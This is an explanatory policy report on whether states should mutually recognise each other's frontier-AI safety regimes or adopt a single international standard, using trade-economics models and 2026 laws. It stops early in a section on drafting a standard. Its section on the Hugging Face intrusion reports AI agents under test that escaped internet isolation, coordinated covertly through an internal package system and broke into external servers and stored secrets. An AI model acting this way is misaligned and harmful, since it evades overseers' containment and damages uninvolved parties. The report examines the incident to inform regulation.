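# Mutual Recognition of National AI Safety Regimes Compared with a Single International Standard

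## National AI safety regimes and the ways to join them

A national AI safety regime consists of a state's rules for frontier AI and the bodies that test models, supervise companies and punish violations. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of these models, but people and firms use them almost everywhere. A government that wants to limit their risks therefore often has to deal with a company that another government already supervises.

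States can join their regimes in two basic ways. Under *mutual recognition*, each state accepts compliance with the other's regime, or the other's test results, in place of its own. Under a single international standard, all states apply the same requirements, and the process of adopting them is called *harmonization*. Trade, aviation, medicines and finance have long used both, along with several arrangements in between. As of October 2026, no state appears to have recognized another's regime for frontier AI.

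### One model, two states

Suppose a developer is headquartered and supervised in state A, its *home state*. The law there requires it to publish a safety framework (a document on how it finds and limits dangerous capabilities), lets it test its own models, and gives it 15 days to report a serious incident. The developer wants to offer a model in state B, the *host state*, where the law requires an outside evaluator and an incident report within 72 hours. The arrangement between A and B determines what the developer must do next.

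Without an arrangement, B will normally apply *national treatment*, which means that foreign products must meet B's requirements on the same terms as domestic ones. B gives no credit for the developer's work in A, so the developer must hire an evaluator whom B accepts, prepare B's documents and set up a second reporting line. B keeps full control, and the developer pays for compliance in both countries.

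B can spare the developer the second round of tests while giving up little itself. Under *recognition of test results*, B still requires an outsider to evaluate the model, but accepts the report of a laboratory in A that B has approved. The laboratory works to B's requirements, not A's, so B has to trust the laboratory's competence and honesty but does not have to assess A's law.

An *equivalence determination* goes further, because B decides that A's rules achieve the same result as its own even if their requirements differ. B might conclude, for example, that 15 days is soon enough because A's supervisor has inspectors inside the company. The developer may then meet B's duty by obeying A's rule, which financial regulators call *substituted compliance*. B often makes this decision unilaterally and can revoke it, without promising A anything or gaining easier entry into A for its own developers.

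Under full mutual recognition, two states, A and B, agree to accept each other's whole regime, so a model that is lawful in A is lawful in B without further steps. B's public then depends on A's supervisor, which B neither appoints nor pays. A careful agreement would leave B some right to act in an emergency, but A would keep day-to-day control.

The two states can reduce that dependence by first agreeing on a *floor*, a minimum that both require and may exceed. They might settle on an outside evaluation and a 72-hour report, and recognize each other's regimes for anything above that. A has to tighten its law before its developers benefit. The drafters must also decide whether B may apply its stricter requirements to the model from A or only to B's own developers. If B may apply them to everyone, A's developer still faces two regimes above the floor; otherwise, the extra requirements burden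 only B's own industry.

Finally, A and B can adopt one rulebook. This removes conflicts between their rules, since both states then require the same evaluation by the same deadline. But the developer may still need two evaluations and have to answer to two supervisors, who can interpret the same rule differently. To avoid the duplicate work, the states also need to recognize each other's tests or set up a joint supervisor.

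### Rules, standards, tests and supervisors

A regime has four parts, each of which a state can accept or refuse separately. The *rule* is the legal duty, such as a developer's duty to find out whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. A *technical standard* specifies how to find out, including which tasks to set, how hard to push the model and what score counts as dangerous. *Conformity assessment* is the testing, inspection, audit or certification that shows whether a particular model meets the requirement. The *supervisor* receives the results, investigates and punishes violations.

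Country B might keep its own rule and accept country A's technical standard as one way to meet it. It might require its own standard but let A's laboratories apply it. Or it might accept A's rules and tests but keep the right to investigate an accident. If the drafters of an agreement write only that the parties "recognize each other's regimes", they leave all of these choices to be argued over later.

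For AI, the technical standard and the assessment are the weak parts. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, counted 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in the laws, guidance and strategies of jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Ninety provide for self-assessment and only thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, with some counted in both groups because they offer a choice. Most name a type of test but do not specify the threshold, the benchmark or what counts as failure. A state that accepts a foreign test result on those terms may be relying on the developer's own assessment against criteria the developer chose.

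### The regimes of 2026

The size thresholds in the table refer to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, a rough proxy for its capability.

| Regime | Whom it covers | Main duty | Does it bind? | Prior permission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; heavier duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, assess systemic risk, report serious incidents | Yes, with fines | Not for models |
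| California: SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | Yes, since January 1, 2026 | No |
| New York: RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Near-identical framework; faster incident reports | From January 1, 2027 | No approval, but a filing before operation |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Frontier developers | Safety framework and outside evaluation | Yes, once in force | No approval step reported |
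| US federal: Executive Order 14409 | Developers of models with advanced cyber capabilities | Early government access before release | No | No |
| China: Interim Measures of 2023 | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Security assessment and algorithm filing for services that can sway opinion | Yes | A filing that works much like one |
| South Korea: Framework Act | AI businesses; top tier above 10²⁶ operations, with two further tests | Assess and manage risk | Yes | No |
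| Japan: guidance and procurement rules | Chiefly suppliers to government | Tests and checks on purchased systems | Not in law | No |
| UK: AI Security Institute | Developers that choose to submit models | Government testing | No | No |

The EU's regime is the most extensive. Schwab and colleagues explain that under the AI Act of 2024, a provider of a model with systemic risk must carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and must report serious incidents to the European AI Office. The Office can demand information, run its own evaluations, and restrict a model's availability on the market or withdraw it. A code of practice supplies the detail, but following it does not create the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonized standard would, and no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models.

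California, by contrast, requires a large developer to publish a framework on how it identifies "catastrophic risk" and to comply with it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The term covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of model behavior: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the control of its developer or user. The developer sets its own thresholds instead of meeting a safety level fixed by law, and the state can penalize it for breaking its framework. For incident reports only, the state may accept an equivalent federal rule in place of its own.

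Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives January 1, 2026, as the effective date of California's law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the code section in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026). That is 0.2 percent of the minimum revenue that qualifies a company as a large developer.

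New York's RAISE Act is a small example of harmonization without a treaty. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law-firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought the act closer to California's law (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a framework under the same ten headings as California's, in almost the same words. A developer still cannot use one compliance process for both states without adjustments. New York requires a critical incident report within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, and New York can fine a repeat offender up to $3 million per violation.

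Illinois has gone further than California and New York. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison covering developments up to June 2026, lists the recently approved SB 315 as requiring third-party evaluation. Earlier versions of the other two states' bills included the same requirement, but legislators removed it before the final texts.

The US federal government relies on voluntary participation by developers. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of models. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, their developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted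 partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as broadly a continuation of the existing, largely voluntary federal approach. The order deals mainly with cyber risk, so even a developer that participates fully would still get no federal finding on biological weapons or loss of control.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, issued in 2023, apply to services offered to the public within China. Providers whose services can sway public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The measures are mainly about content, so a foreign supervisor would learn little about catastrophic risk from a certificate of compliance.

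Of the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU and South Korea have written binding duties for model developers on their own initiative. South Korea's top tier applies only to models that pass all three of its tests: training above 10²⁶ operations, state-of-the-art capability and severity of risk. In their abstract, Schwab and colleagues find no binding evaluation duty on developers outside the EU, but in their chapter on evaluation they count Article 30 of the Korean act as one. They consistently describe Korea's duties of risk assessment and risk management as binding.

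Neither Japan nor the UK has a law that imposes safety duties on developers of general-purpose models. The UK's AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. Japan uses ministry guidance and government procurement conditions. This guidance may bind companies more than its legal form suggests, since a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand it to mean "obey".

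These differences matter for states A and B. The EU presumes systemic risk in a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, but the same model falls below the thresholds in California, New York and South Korea. If the EU accepted compliance with Korean law in place of its own for such a model, it would be accepting compliance with duties that do not apply to the model. States therefore need to compare whom their rules cover before comparing the duties they impose.

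### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most states will face these questions as host states. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty "AI middle powers", which have no frontier developer of their own but are influential as markets or rule-makers. They include the EU, France, Germany, the UK, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil, Kenya and Singapore. Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' publications, accepting only primary texts. They coded every relevant provision under four headings: systemic risk assessment, evaluation and verification, prohibitions with monitoring, and serious incident reporting. When a complete search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

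The search found 101 instruments with 382 provisions. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one provision under each of the four headings, but only 85 of the provisions, or 22 percent, are binding law in force. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of those 85, and ten jurisdictions have none. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, six are in binding law. Outside the EU, no provider has a binding duty to report serious AI incidents.

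The twenty jurisdictions all govern AI through ministries and supervisors that already existed. Close to four in five of the 144 bodies named in the instruments are older than their work on AI, and they reach the companies they already oversaw: banks, online platforms and suppliers to government. Brazil, for example, has 18 binding provisions, more than any other jurisdiction except the EU, and they are in criminal, judicial and electoral instruments. One of them governs how courts use AI. Eleven jurisdictions have also set up a body that can evaluate models, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the jurisdictions have converged on the form of governance and the institutions that carry it out, but not on binding duties for those who build the models.

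The study is a working paper that records what texts require, not what companies do, so it would have missed the force of Japanese guidance without the interview. Its categories come partly from the EU AI Act, so the EU's full coverage of them is less surprising. Its authors chose the sample deliberately and warn against generalizing from it. The sample also leaves out the two countries where developers train most frontier models.

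CSIS is more hopeful. It found four duties recurring across nine frameworks, which it calls an emerging global baseline: adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. But six of the nine are American state bills, several of them closely related, and two of the others are voluntary: the commitments that AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024 and a proposal by the developer Anthropic. The comparison is good evidence that a small circle of legislators and companies has settled on a common type of rule, but weak evidence about the rest of the world, where the count by Schwab and colleagues is the better guide.

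A host state that imposes no binding duties on developers has none to waive when it recognizes another state's regime. Kenya, for example, could recognize the EU's regime without reducing any developer's work. Such a state has to decide whether to rely on a foreign supervisor, and what information and influence it can get in return.

### How far any regime is licensing

*Licensing*, in the strict sense, means a developer needs a regulator's permission before training or releasing a model. OpenAI publicly advocated it in 2023, according to CSIS. None of the American or European regimes in the table has adopted it for models.

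On paper, New York comes closest to requiring approval before release. S. 8828 bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons but contains no safety case for an official to approve or reject, so the requirement is more like company registration than drug approval. The EU's strongest power over models is to withdraw them from the market after release. The EU also provides for the AI Office to assess certain systems built on general-purpose models before those systems are released, but the assessment covers the finished system and its use, not the underlying model.

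After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities, the White House considered requiring a government review before release. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials spoke of an "FDA for AI", after the American drug regulator. The section on frontier models in the June order does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, though Congress could still create a license. Ten days after the order, according to CSIS, the government used an export control directive to block access to Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable, for people who are not US citizens. Such a directive can close a foreign market overnight, regardless of what that country has agreed to recognize.

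China comes closest to being an exception. Its measures use the term "filing", but the authorities review a service before they accept the filing, and in practice providers wait for the result before launching publicly.

The lack of licenses rules out the simplest model for an agreement, in which countries recognize each other's licenses. Aviation authorities can recognize each other's certificates because each certificate records an official decision that a particular aircraft design is safe. Most AI supervisors make no such decision, so today they could recognize only a published framework, an incident report or, in a few places, an evaluation.

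### Deadlock and the race to the weakest regime

People who distrust a single standard expect states to argue over its text for years while AI models improve. National rules already differ. Schwab and colleagues found that four jurisdictions address loss of control over an AI system in different ways. Ethics principles in the United Arab Emirates forbid AI to hurt or deceive people autonomously, a framework in New South Wales limits self-replication, Indian guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's code obliges a developer not to proceed. No two of them share a threshold or a trigger. The American states disagree on outside evaluation even though they share a language and legal tradition. Schwab and colleagues also cite Anton Leicht, a critic of middle-power regulation, who argues that no international instrument can bind a US government that treats control over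 domestic AI development as a strategic imperative.

Mutual recognition requires either no common text or a much shorter one, which alarms its critics. If approval in one state opens every market, a developer needs to satisfy only the most lenient state. It can move its headquarters there, or threaten to, and governments that want the jobs and tax revenue have a reason to loosen their rules. This is the *race to the weakest regime*. In the case of A and B, the developer leaves A for a third state, C, which requires no tests, and B must still admit the model because it has promised to recognize C's approvals.

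The strength of that pull depends on what compliance costs, and the literature that Schwab and colleagues review is split on this. Some argue that a company can sell the same trained model everywhere and vary only the documents around it, giving strict markets full disclosure and lenient ones the minimum at little expense. Others argue that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice change the model itself. Since a separate version for each market would be expensive, companies would then follow the strictest large market's requirements everywhere. If the second view is right, a developer would save little by moving to C as long as it still had to meet the EU's own requirements. If the EU agreed to recognize C, the developer could meet C's requirements instead.

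## When recognition works better than a common rule, and when worse

A state that supervises an AI developer can have a motive to loosen its rules, because its own companies and workers bear most of the cost of strict rules, while much of the harm those rules prevent might fall in other states. Economists have built formal models of this problem, mostly for cars, food and electrical goods. They reach different conclusions about mutual recognition, largely because they make different assumptions about who is harmed by a bad product and whether buyers can tell that it is bad. Negotiators can ask the same two questions about any proposed AI rule.

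### A worked example

In this illustration with invented numbers, *s* is the strictness of the rules for a developer. Each unit of strictness prevents harm worth 10, and compliance costs s²/2, so each further step costs more than the one before. The joint benefit to all states is therefore 10s − s²/2, which reaches its maximum of 50 at s = 10, where the next step would cost as much as it saves.

Suppose A writes the rule, and B has promised to admit whatever A approves. A bears the full cost of the rule but only 30 percent of the harm, so it maximizes 3s − s²/2 and chooses s = 3. The joint value is then 25.5, or 51 percent of the maximum. This can happen even if A's officials are honest and competent and no developer threatens to leave.

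A shared floor of 8 yields 48, or 96 percent of the best. This floor is a fifth below the ideal but recovers nearly all the lost value, because the last few units of strictness add little net value. A floor of 12 would also yield 48. Negotiators can therefore do well with a rough guess at the ideal level, which nobody knows for AI, as long as the guess is well above 3.

The floor needs some enforcement, because each state gains by relaxing its own rules while the other stays strict. Suppose A and B each have a developer, and 70 percent of the harm from each developer falls on the other state. If both follow their own interest and choose a strictness of 3, each gets a payoff of 25.5. If both keep to 8, each gets 48. But if B keeps to 8 while A drops to 3, A gets 60.5 and B gets 13, because A saves on compliance while B's rules still protect it.

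National treatment produces the opposite error. Suppose B sets the rule for everything sold on its market, and all the harm from those sales falls in B. B then counts the full benefit of 10s. If it ignores the fifth of the cost that foreign shareholders bear, it chooses s = 12.5, which yields a joint value of 46.9. If it ignored half the cost, it would choose s = 20, and compliance costs would equal the entire benefit. Neither principle is better in general, since the size of each error depends on how much of the benefit or cost the rule-maker ignores.

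### Too much regulation or too little

In *A Comparative Institutional Analysis of Agreements on Product Standards*, Costinot (2008) derives both errors from one model. Two identical countries have one firm each, and both firms sell in both countries. A firm can make a clean version of its product or a cheaper one that pollutes the country where people use it. Buyers have no reason to pay extra for the clean version, because one person's purchase adds almost nothing to the pollution, so firms make it only if a government requires them to. Each government cares about its own consumers, pollution at home and its own firm's profits.

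Costinot assumes that governments cannot write a treaty with the right rule for every product, because new products keep appearing and drafting is expensive. They can only commit to a general principle. Without one, each government imposes a stricter standard on the foreign firm than on its own to shift profits home, and when both do this, both countries lose. National treatment and mutual recognition each end this discrimination, but each distorts the decision about when to regulate.

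In the model, a government bans the dirty version once the harm from each unit passes some threshold. The efficient threshold maximizes the two countries' joint welfare. Under national treatment, a government writes the rule for its own market and ignores the foreign firm's lost profits, so it bans products whose harm is too small to justify the expense. Under mutual recognition, it writes the rule for its own firm, wherever that firm sells. A strict rule would reduce the firm's export sales, while the pollution from those exports falls on foreigners, so the government sets the threshold too high.

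Suppose the clean version costs 0.1 more per unit, on a scale where the most any buyer would pay for the product is 1. By Costinot's equations, a ban is then efficient once the harm per unit exceeds about 0.127. Governments impose it from 0.095 under national treatment, but only from 0.298 under mutual recognition. Across the range of costs that Costinot allows, the threshold is three quarters of the efficient one under national treatment and 2.2 to 2.5 times the efficient one under mutual recognition.

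Neither principle leads to a ban when harms are very small, which is the right result, and both do when harms are very large. Recognition does better for harms from 0.095 to 0.127, and national treatment does better from 0.127 to 0.298, a range more than five times as wide. Costinot concludes that states should prefer national treatment when they trade many goods that cause large harms. The figures come from a very simple model and are no guide to the right thresholds for AI, but the reason that one threshold is too low and the other too high still applies.

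Even the figure of 0.298 is somewhat optimistic. For harms between 0.298 and about 0.339, each government would regulate only if the other did, and Costinot assumes that they coordinate and both regulate. If they don't, harms in this range also go unregulated.

Over-regulation under national treatment is more certain than under-regulation under recognition, because it requires only that a government ignore foreigners' profits, which most governments do. Under-regulation requires a government to sacrifice some of its own consumers' welfare for its firm's profits. As Costinot points out, a government that cares equally about everyone at home might refuse to do this under other forms of competition, for instance if firms compete on price. Under-regulation returns if the government gives extra weight to profits, as one that regards its AI developers as a strategic asset probably does.

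Unlike the countries in the model, most states in the AI case have no firm of their own. If both firms in the model belonged to one country, the threshold under national treatment would fall from three quarters of the efficient level to half, because the host state would have no profits to lose. The home state would have no reason of its own to regulate the exported products. Both errors are therefore worse in a market with two or three home states and many host states.

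A strict state's choice also depends on its partner. In Costinot's analysis, a rich country has more reason to prefer national treatment if it trades with a poor country, which is less willing to regulate, rather than with another rich one, because recognition would expose its public to dirtier imports. Under national treatment it keeps its own rule at home, while its exporters benefit from the looser rule abroad. The EU would be in a similar position if it were deciding whether to recognize the rules of a state that places few binding duties on developers.

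The EU's internal market combines mutual recognition with common rules. Member states first agree on essential requirements and then recognize each other's rules for the rest. Costinot observes that the choice between recognition and national treatment would not matter if the essential requirements described the product completely. In practice they never do, so member states keep some incentive to under-regulate whatever the requirements leave out.

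### When a product harms only its buyer

*The “New” Economics of Trade Agreements* (Grossman, McCalman and Staiger, 2021) is more favorable to recognition, but only under a narrow condition. In its model, firms can enter freely until profits disappear, so governments compete for firms rather than profits. Consumers benefit from having firms in their own country because local goods have no shipping costs. Consumers in the two countries also want different things. A firm can make a separate version for each market, but its design costs rise as the versions differ more.

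If a product affects only the person who buys it, firms in this model already strike the right balance between suiting each market and saving on design, so no government needs to regulate. Yet each government, acting alone, would impose awkward requirements on imports to drive out foreign firms and attract firms to its own territory.

Mutual recognition solves this problem where national treatment does not, but only if each state may permit at least two standards. The efficient outcome involves four versions of the product, because firms in each of the two countries make one version for home and a somewhat different one for export. Under national treatment, a government must offer the same standards to everyone, so it has no incentive to include the one that suits foreign firms. Under mutual recognition, each government permits the versions that suit its own firms at home and abroad, and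 its partner has to admit them.

The result fails once a product harms people other than its buyer, even if the harm stays in the country where the product is sold. Suppose the two governments start with four efficient standards between them. Firms can use any of the four, and they will choose the most profitable one rather than the one meant for them. Each government also gains by slightly loosening the standard for its exports, because this attracts firms while consumers abroad suffer the additional harm.

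Grossman and colleagues support coordinating national rules when products harm bystanders, but not uniformity for its own sake. In their model, an efficient agreement must then settle the details of each country's rules. The best standards still differ between countries and are more lenient for imports, because adapting a product to a foreign market costs more relative to sales there.

They suggest that states negotiate directly over goods that cause severe harm to others and recognize each other's standards for other goods, unless a state can prove harm. They leave harm that crosses borders out of their model because it obviously requires cooperation. Their strongest result in favor of recognition therefore concerns the kind of product least like an AI model that can help someone build a weapon.

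### Why other models favor recognition

A common rule also has a drawback when states want different levels of protection. Suppose A still prefers a strictness of 10, but B prefers 6, and the harm from each developer stays in its home state. A single rule of 8 is too lax for A and too strict for B, and each loses 2 compared with its own ideal. Under recognition, each keeps its preferred rule and loses nothing. The loss grows faster than the disagreement. If the two ideals were 12 apart instead of 4, each state would lose 18 under a rule halfway between them.

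This result holds only if the harm stays in the state that wrote the rule. If B's developer sells its model in A and the harm occurs there, A's public gets a strictness of 6 under recognition when it wanted 10. A loses 8, four times its loss under the common rule. Economists would still call this harm local because it stays in the country where people use the product, but that label can mislead a negotiator because another state wrote the rule.

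In Lutz's *International Coordination of Quality Standards and Vertical Product Differentiation* (2003), the harm from a weak standard falls on buyers who can see it. Two firms first choose the quality of their products and then compete on price. They choose different levels of quality to avoid a price war, which leaves quality lower than either government would like. Minimum standards raise quality and intensify competition. Both firms lose profits, but under mutual recognition the consumers in each region gain more than the local firm loses.

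Mutual recognition is the only arrangement in Lutz's comparison that always makes both regions better off than no regulation. The less advanced region always prefers it to the alternatives, while the more advanced region prefers it only if its firm has a large cost advantage, and otherwise prefers harmonization. In Lutz's model, low quality harms only buyers, who recognize it and pay less. A company choosing an AI system to sort its invoices may be in that position, but the public has no comparable way to judge whether an AI model could help a stranger make a pathogen.

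Jørgensen and Schröder (2014), in *Harmonization versus Mutual Recognition*, worry that firms will capture the process of choosing a common standard. Their model has a monopolist in one country and two competitors in the other, and different national standards initially prevent all trade. Under recognition, all three firms can sell in both countries. Under harmonization, only products that meet a single common standard can cross the border, and the firms bid to make their own standard the common one.

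If products are close substitutes and firms compete on price, a monopolist facing two foreign competitors lobbies successfully for harmonization and then gets its own standard adopted. It can then export, while the competitors remain shut out of its home market. If firms compete on quantity instead, the two competitors succeed in lobbying for mutual recognition. The risk that harmonization will favor one firm applies to frontier AI, because there are few developers and they help write the standards. A common rule modeled on one company's internal procedures could keep rivals out without making anyone safer.

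However, the model can't be used to decide how strict a safety rule should be, because it ignores the legitimate reasons for standards, including consumer safety, as Jørgensen and Schröder acknowledge. They also cite Chen and Mattoo's finding that recognition agreements in the EU promoted trade more uniformly than harmonization did. But more trade in a product that harms bystanders can leave people worse off.

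The case for recognition is simplest when standards differ but protect people equally well. Cai and Jørgensen (2017), in *Mutual Recognition for Sale*, give the example of seat-belt anchorages, for which the EU and the United States prescribe different designs. Investigators have found the designs equally safe, yet carmakers must comply with both. In Cai and Jørgensen's model, one government can pay the other to change its standard, and the two settle on recognition. A single design would force one side to adapt without saving any lives.

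Recognition can still create a burden when two standards protect people equally, because the standards may call for different products and somebody has to deal with the difference. According to *A welfare analysis of the principle of mutual recognition* (2013), the principle moves this burden from firms to consumers and leaves some people worse off. In AI, a hospital in B might receive a safety report written for A's regulator and have to work out what its terms mean in B.

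Costinot also considers standards that make products compatible, such as television formats. Under national treatment, each government imposes its own firm's format at home, even when a shared format would not benefit users. Under recognition, governments standardize too rarely when a shared format would bring large benefits. A common format for AI safety reports is worth more if supervisors want to combine incident reports from several countries and search them for patterns, which weakens the case for recognizing each country's format.

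### Which AI harms stay at home

The table below applies these arguments to several AI harms. "Host rule" means national treatment by the state where people use the model.

| Harm | Who suffers | What the theory favors |
|---|---|---|
| A writing assistant produces poor contracts | The buyer, who can compare products | Recognition |
| A health chatbot gives dangerous advice | The user, who often cannot judge it | Host rule or shared floor |
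| A hiring tool discriminates | Job applicants in the country of use | Host rule or shared floor |
| A model helps someone make a pathogen or attack a network | People in any country | Shared floor for every home state |
| Agents escape from a developer's internal test | People in any country | Shared floor for development and testing |

The health chatbot is in a different row from the writing assistant because its user may not notice the defect. Costinot expects a lack of information to have the same effect as harm to bystanders, since buyers who cannot tell two versions apart will not pay more for the safer one. Labels would help a little, but they cost money and many people would not understand them. A published safety framework is a kind of label that may inform a specialist without helping a patient.

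A state can use its own rule to protect its public from discrimination and other harms that occur where a system is used. The main drawback is duplicate compliance. States also disagree widely about some of these harms, especially about what a chatbot may tell the public on politics, so a single rule would force large compromises for little benefit. China and the EU don't need a common position on political speech to agree on tests for biological risk.

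A host rule offers much less protection when the harm can start anywhere. If B bans an unsafe model but C allows it, a criminal in C can still use it to attack a hospital in B. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers mainly dangers of this kind. B needs C to have a good rule, and B's own requirements cannot provide that.

Costinot briefly discusses cross-border pollution and finds one advantage for recognition. A home state that sets one rule for everything its firm sells will count whatever part of the worldwide harm reaches its own territory. Under national treatment, each state considers only the sales in its own market and ignores pollution from sales elsewhere. This does not settle which principle is better, because ignoring that pollution may also offset national treatment's tendency to over-regulate. A home state that counts only its own share of the harm also still sets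 too lax a rule, as A did at 3.

The models also fit catastrophic harm badly, and they probably understate the danger of leaving even one lenient state out of an agreement. In Costinot's model, pollution increases with each unit sold, so a product with few customers does little damage. But one user might be enough to cause a disaster with an AI model, so a small state that attracts a single careless developer could put everyone at risk even if almost nobody buys the product.

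A single general-purpose model can cause every harm in the table. Grossman and colleagues suggest negotiating over some goods and recognizing standards for others, but a model that drafts contracts may also be able to find security holes, so states would have to divide the duties instead of the products. For the same model, they could accept each other's rules on user documentation, keep their own on hiring and agree on a minimum standard for dangerous capabilities. The developer would have to deal with several arrangements at once, but no state would have to recognize another's rules on a duty where doing so is unsafe.

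### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform where developers share models and data. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was measuring the cyber capabilities of several models with reduced safeguards. The agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and turned an internal system for managing software packages into a message board, where they coordinated without human direction.

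Between July 11 and 13, the agents used exposed credentials and software vulnerabilities to run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that they broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on July 19.

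*OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that most of the activity in the breach came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part. The harm from the research model arose before any sale, so a host state had no sale to prohibit and no certificate to reject, and a rule enforced through market access could not have prevented it.

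The comparison between national treatment and recognition changes when the danger comes from a laboratory's internal tests. For an ordinary product, a state that distrusts its partner can refuse recognition and apply its own rule at the border. Refusal gives no protection against danger from internal tests, so other states depend on the home state to regulate how developers isolate and monitor the models they test. A minimum standard that applied only from a model's release would not have covered the research model.

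The intrusion is better evidence about timing than about borders, because OpenAI and Hugging Face both have their headquarters in the United States, so an American regulator had reasons to protect both the developer and the victim. Another reported incident extended beyond the United States. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* carries a Reuters report that outside researchers have linked OpenAI's agents to activity on a dormant German wiki site. The same report describes evidence that agents took over two Hugging Face accounts on May 13 and used them to probe the platform, two months before the main attack.

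OpenAI wrote the main technical report itself. It asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, for an analysis, but only of events between July 7 and 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The May activity falls outside that period, and an independent researcher in Germany found much of the evidence for it. A foreign supervisor that had relied on the company's reports would have learned of the May activity late.

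Anthropic and Meta have had the same problem as OpenAI. Axios reports that both have said their models hacked real systems during tests before deployment. Anthropic found three such cases when it searched more than 140,000 of its evaluation runs, according to the German report *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* from Hardwareluxx. In those cases, misconfigured test environments had left the models connected to the internet.

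Whether a host state's law can apply to such events is now an open question in the EU. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the dispute in October. According to Hardwareluxx's summary, the European Commission considered the companies' voluntary disclosures inadequate and demanded more information about security, outside evaluations and monitoring. The Commission had not found a violation or imposed a penalty.

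The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing under real-world conditions. Experts therefore doubt that it covers these incidents. A Commission official disagreed, arguing that the Act can apply when a model's escape from a test affects the EU market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

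The EU has more influence over OpenAI and Anthropic than most host states do, because both companies want to sell other models there. It can use that influence to demand information about a model that neither company offers to Europeans. But a demand made in October could not contain agents that had escaped in July. The home state is better placed to inspect the test before it begins.

Home states can leave the same gap in their own laws. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress on July 23, names the Hugging Face incident as an example of AI systems evading human control. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the government orders it. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that developers would have to report dangerous events only if they occurred outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Depending on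 how regulators read that phrase, a state that recognized the American regime might never receive a report of an escape like the one in July.

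## Writing and revising a single international standard

A host state relies on home states to contain dangerous models during tests, so it needs every home state to have an adequate containment rule. A single international standard is the most direct way to achieve this, and it spares the host state from studying each foreign law before trusting it.

A common text also cuts duplicate work. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites collections of more than 200 American laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 related international standards, and reports that companies are unsure which of these to follow and which auditors to hire. Under one standard, a single audit could serve every market if states also accepted each other's auditors. A single standard would also help supervisors, who can compare test results from different countries only if the laboratories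 used the same tasks and the same scale.

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) find further advantages of a single body in the history of other treaties. Poor states and civil society groups can follow one organization more easily than a dozen. A strong central body also influences negotiations outside its own field. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade restrictions for fear of a conflict with the World Trade Organization. Separate bodies can undo each other's work. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse gases, and states took nearly three decades to agree on a correction.

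### From a forum to a revised text

States that want a common standard have to choose a forum, agree on its scope, draft the text, adopt it, give it legal force at home, check compliance and revise it.

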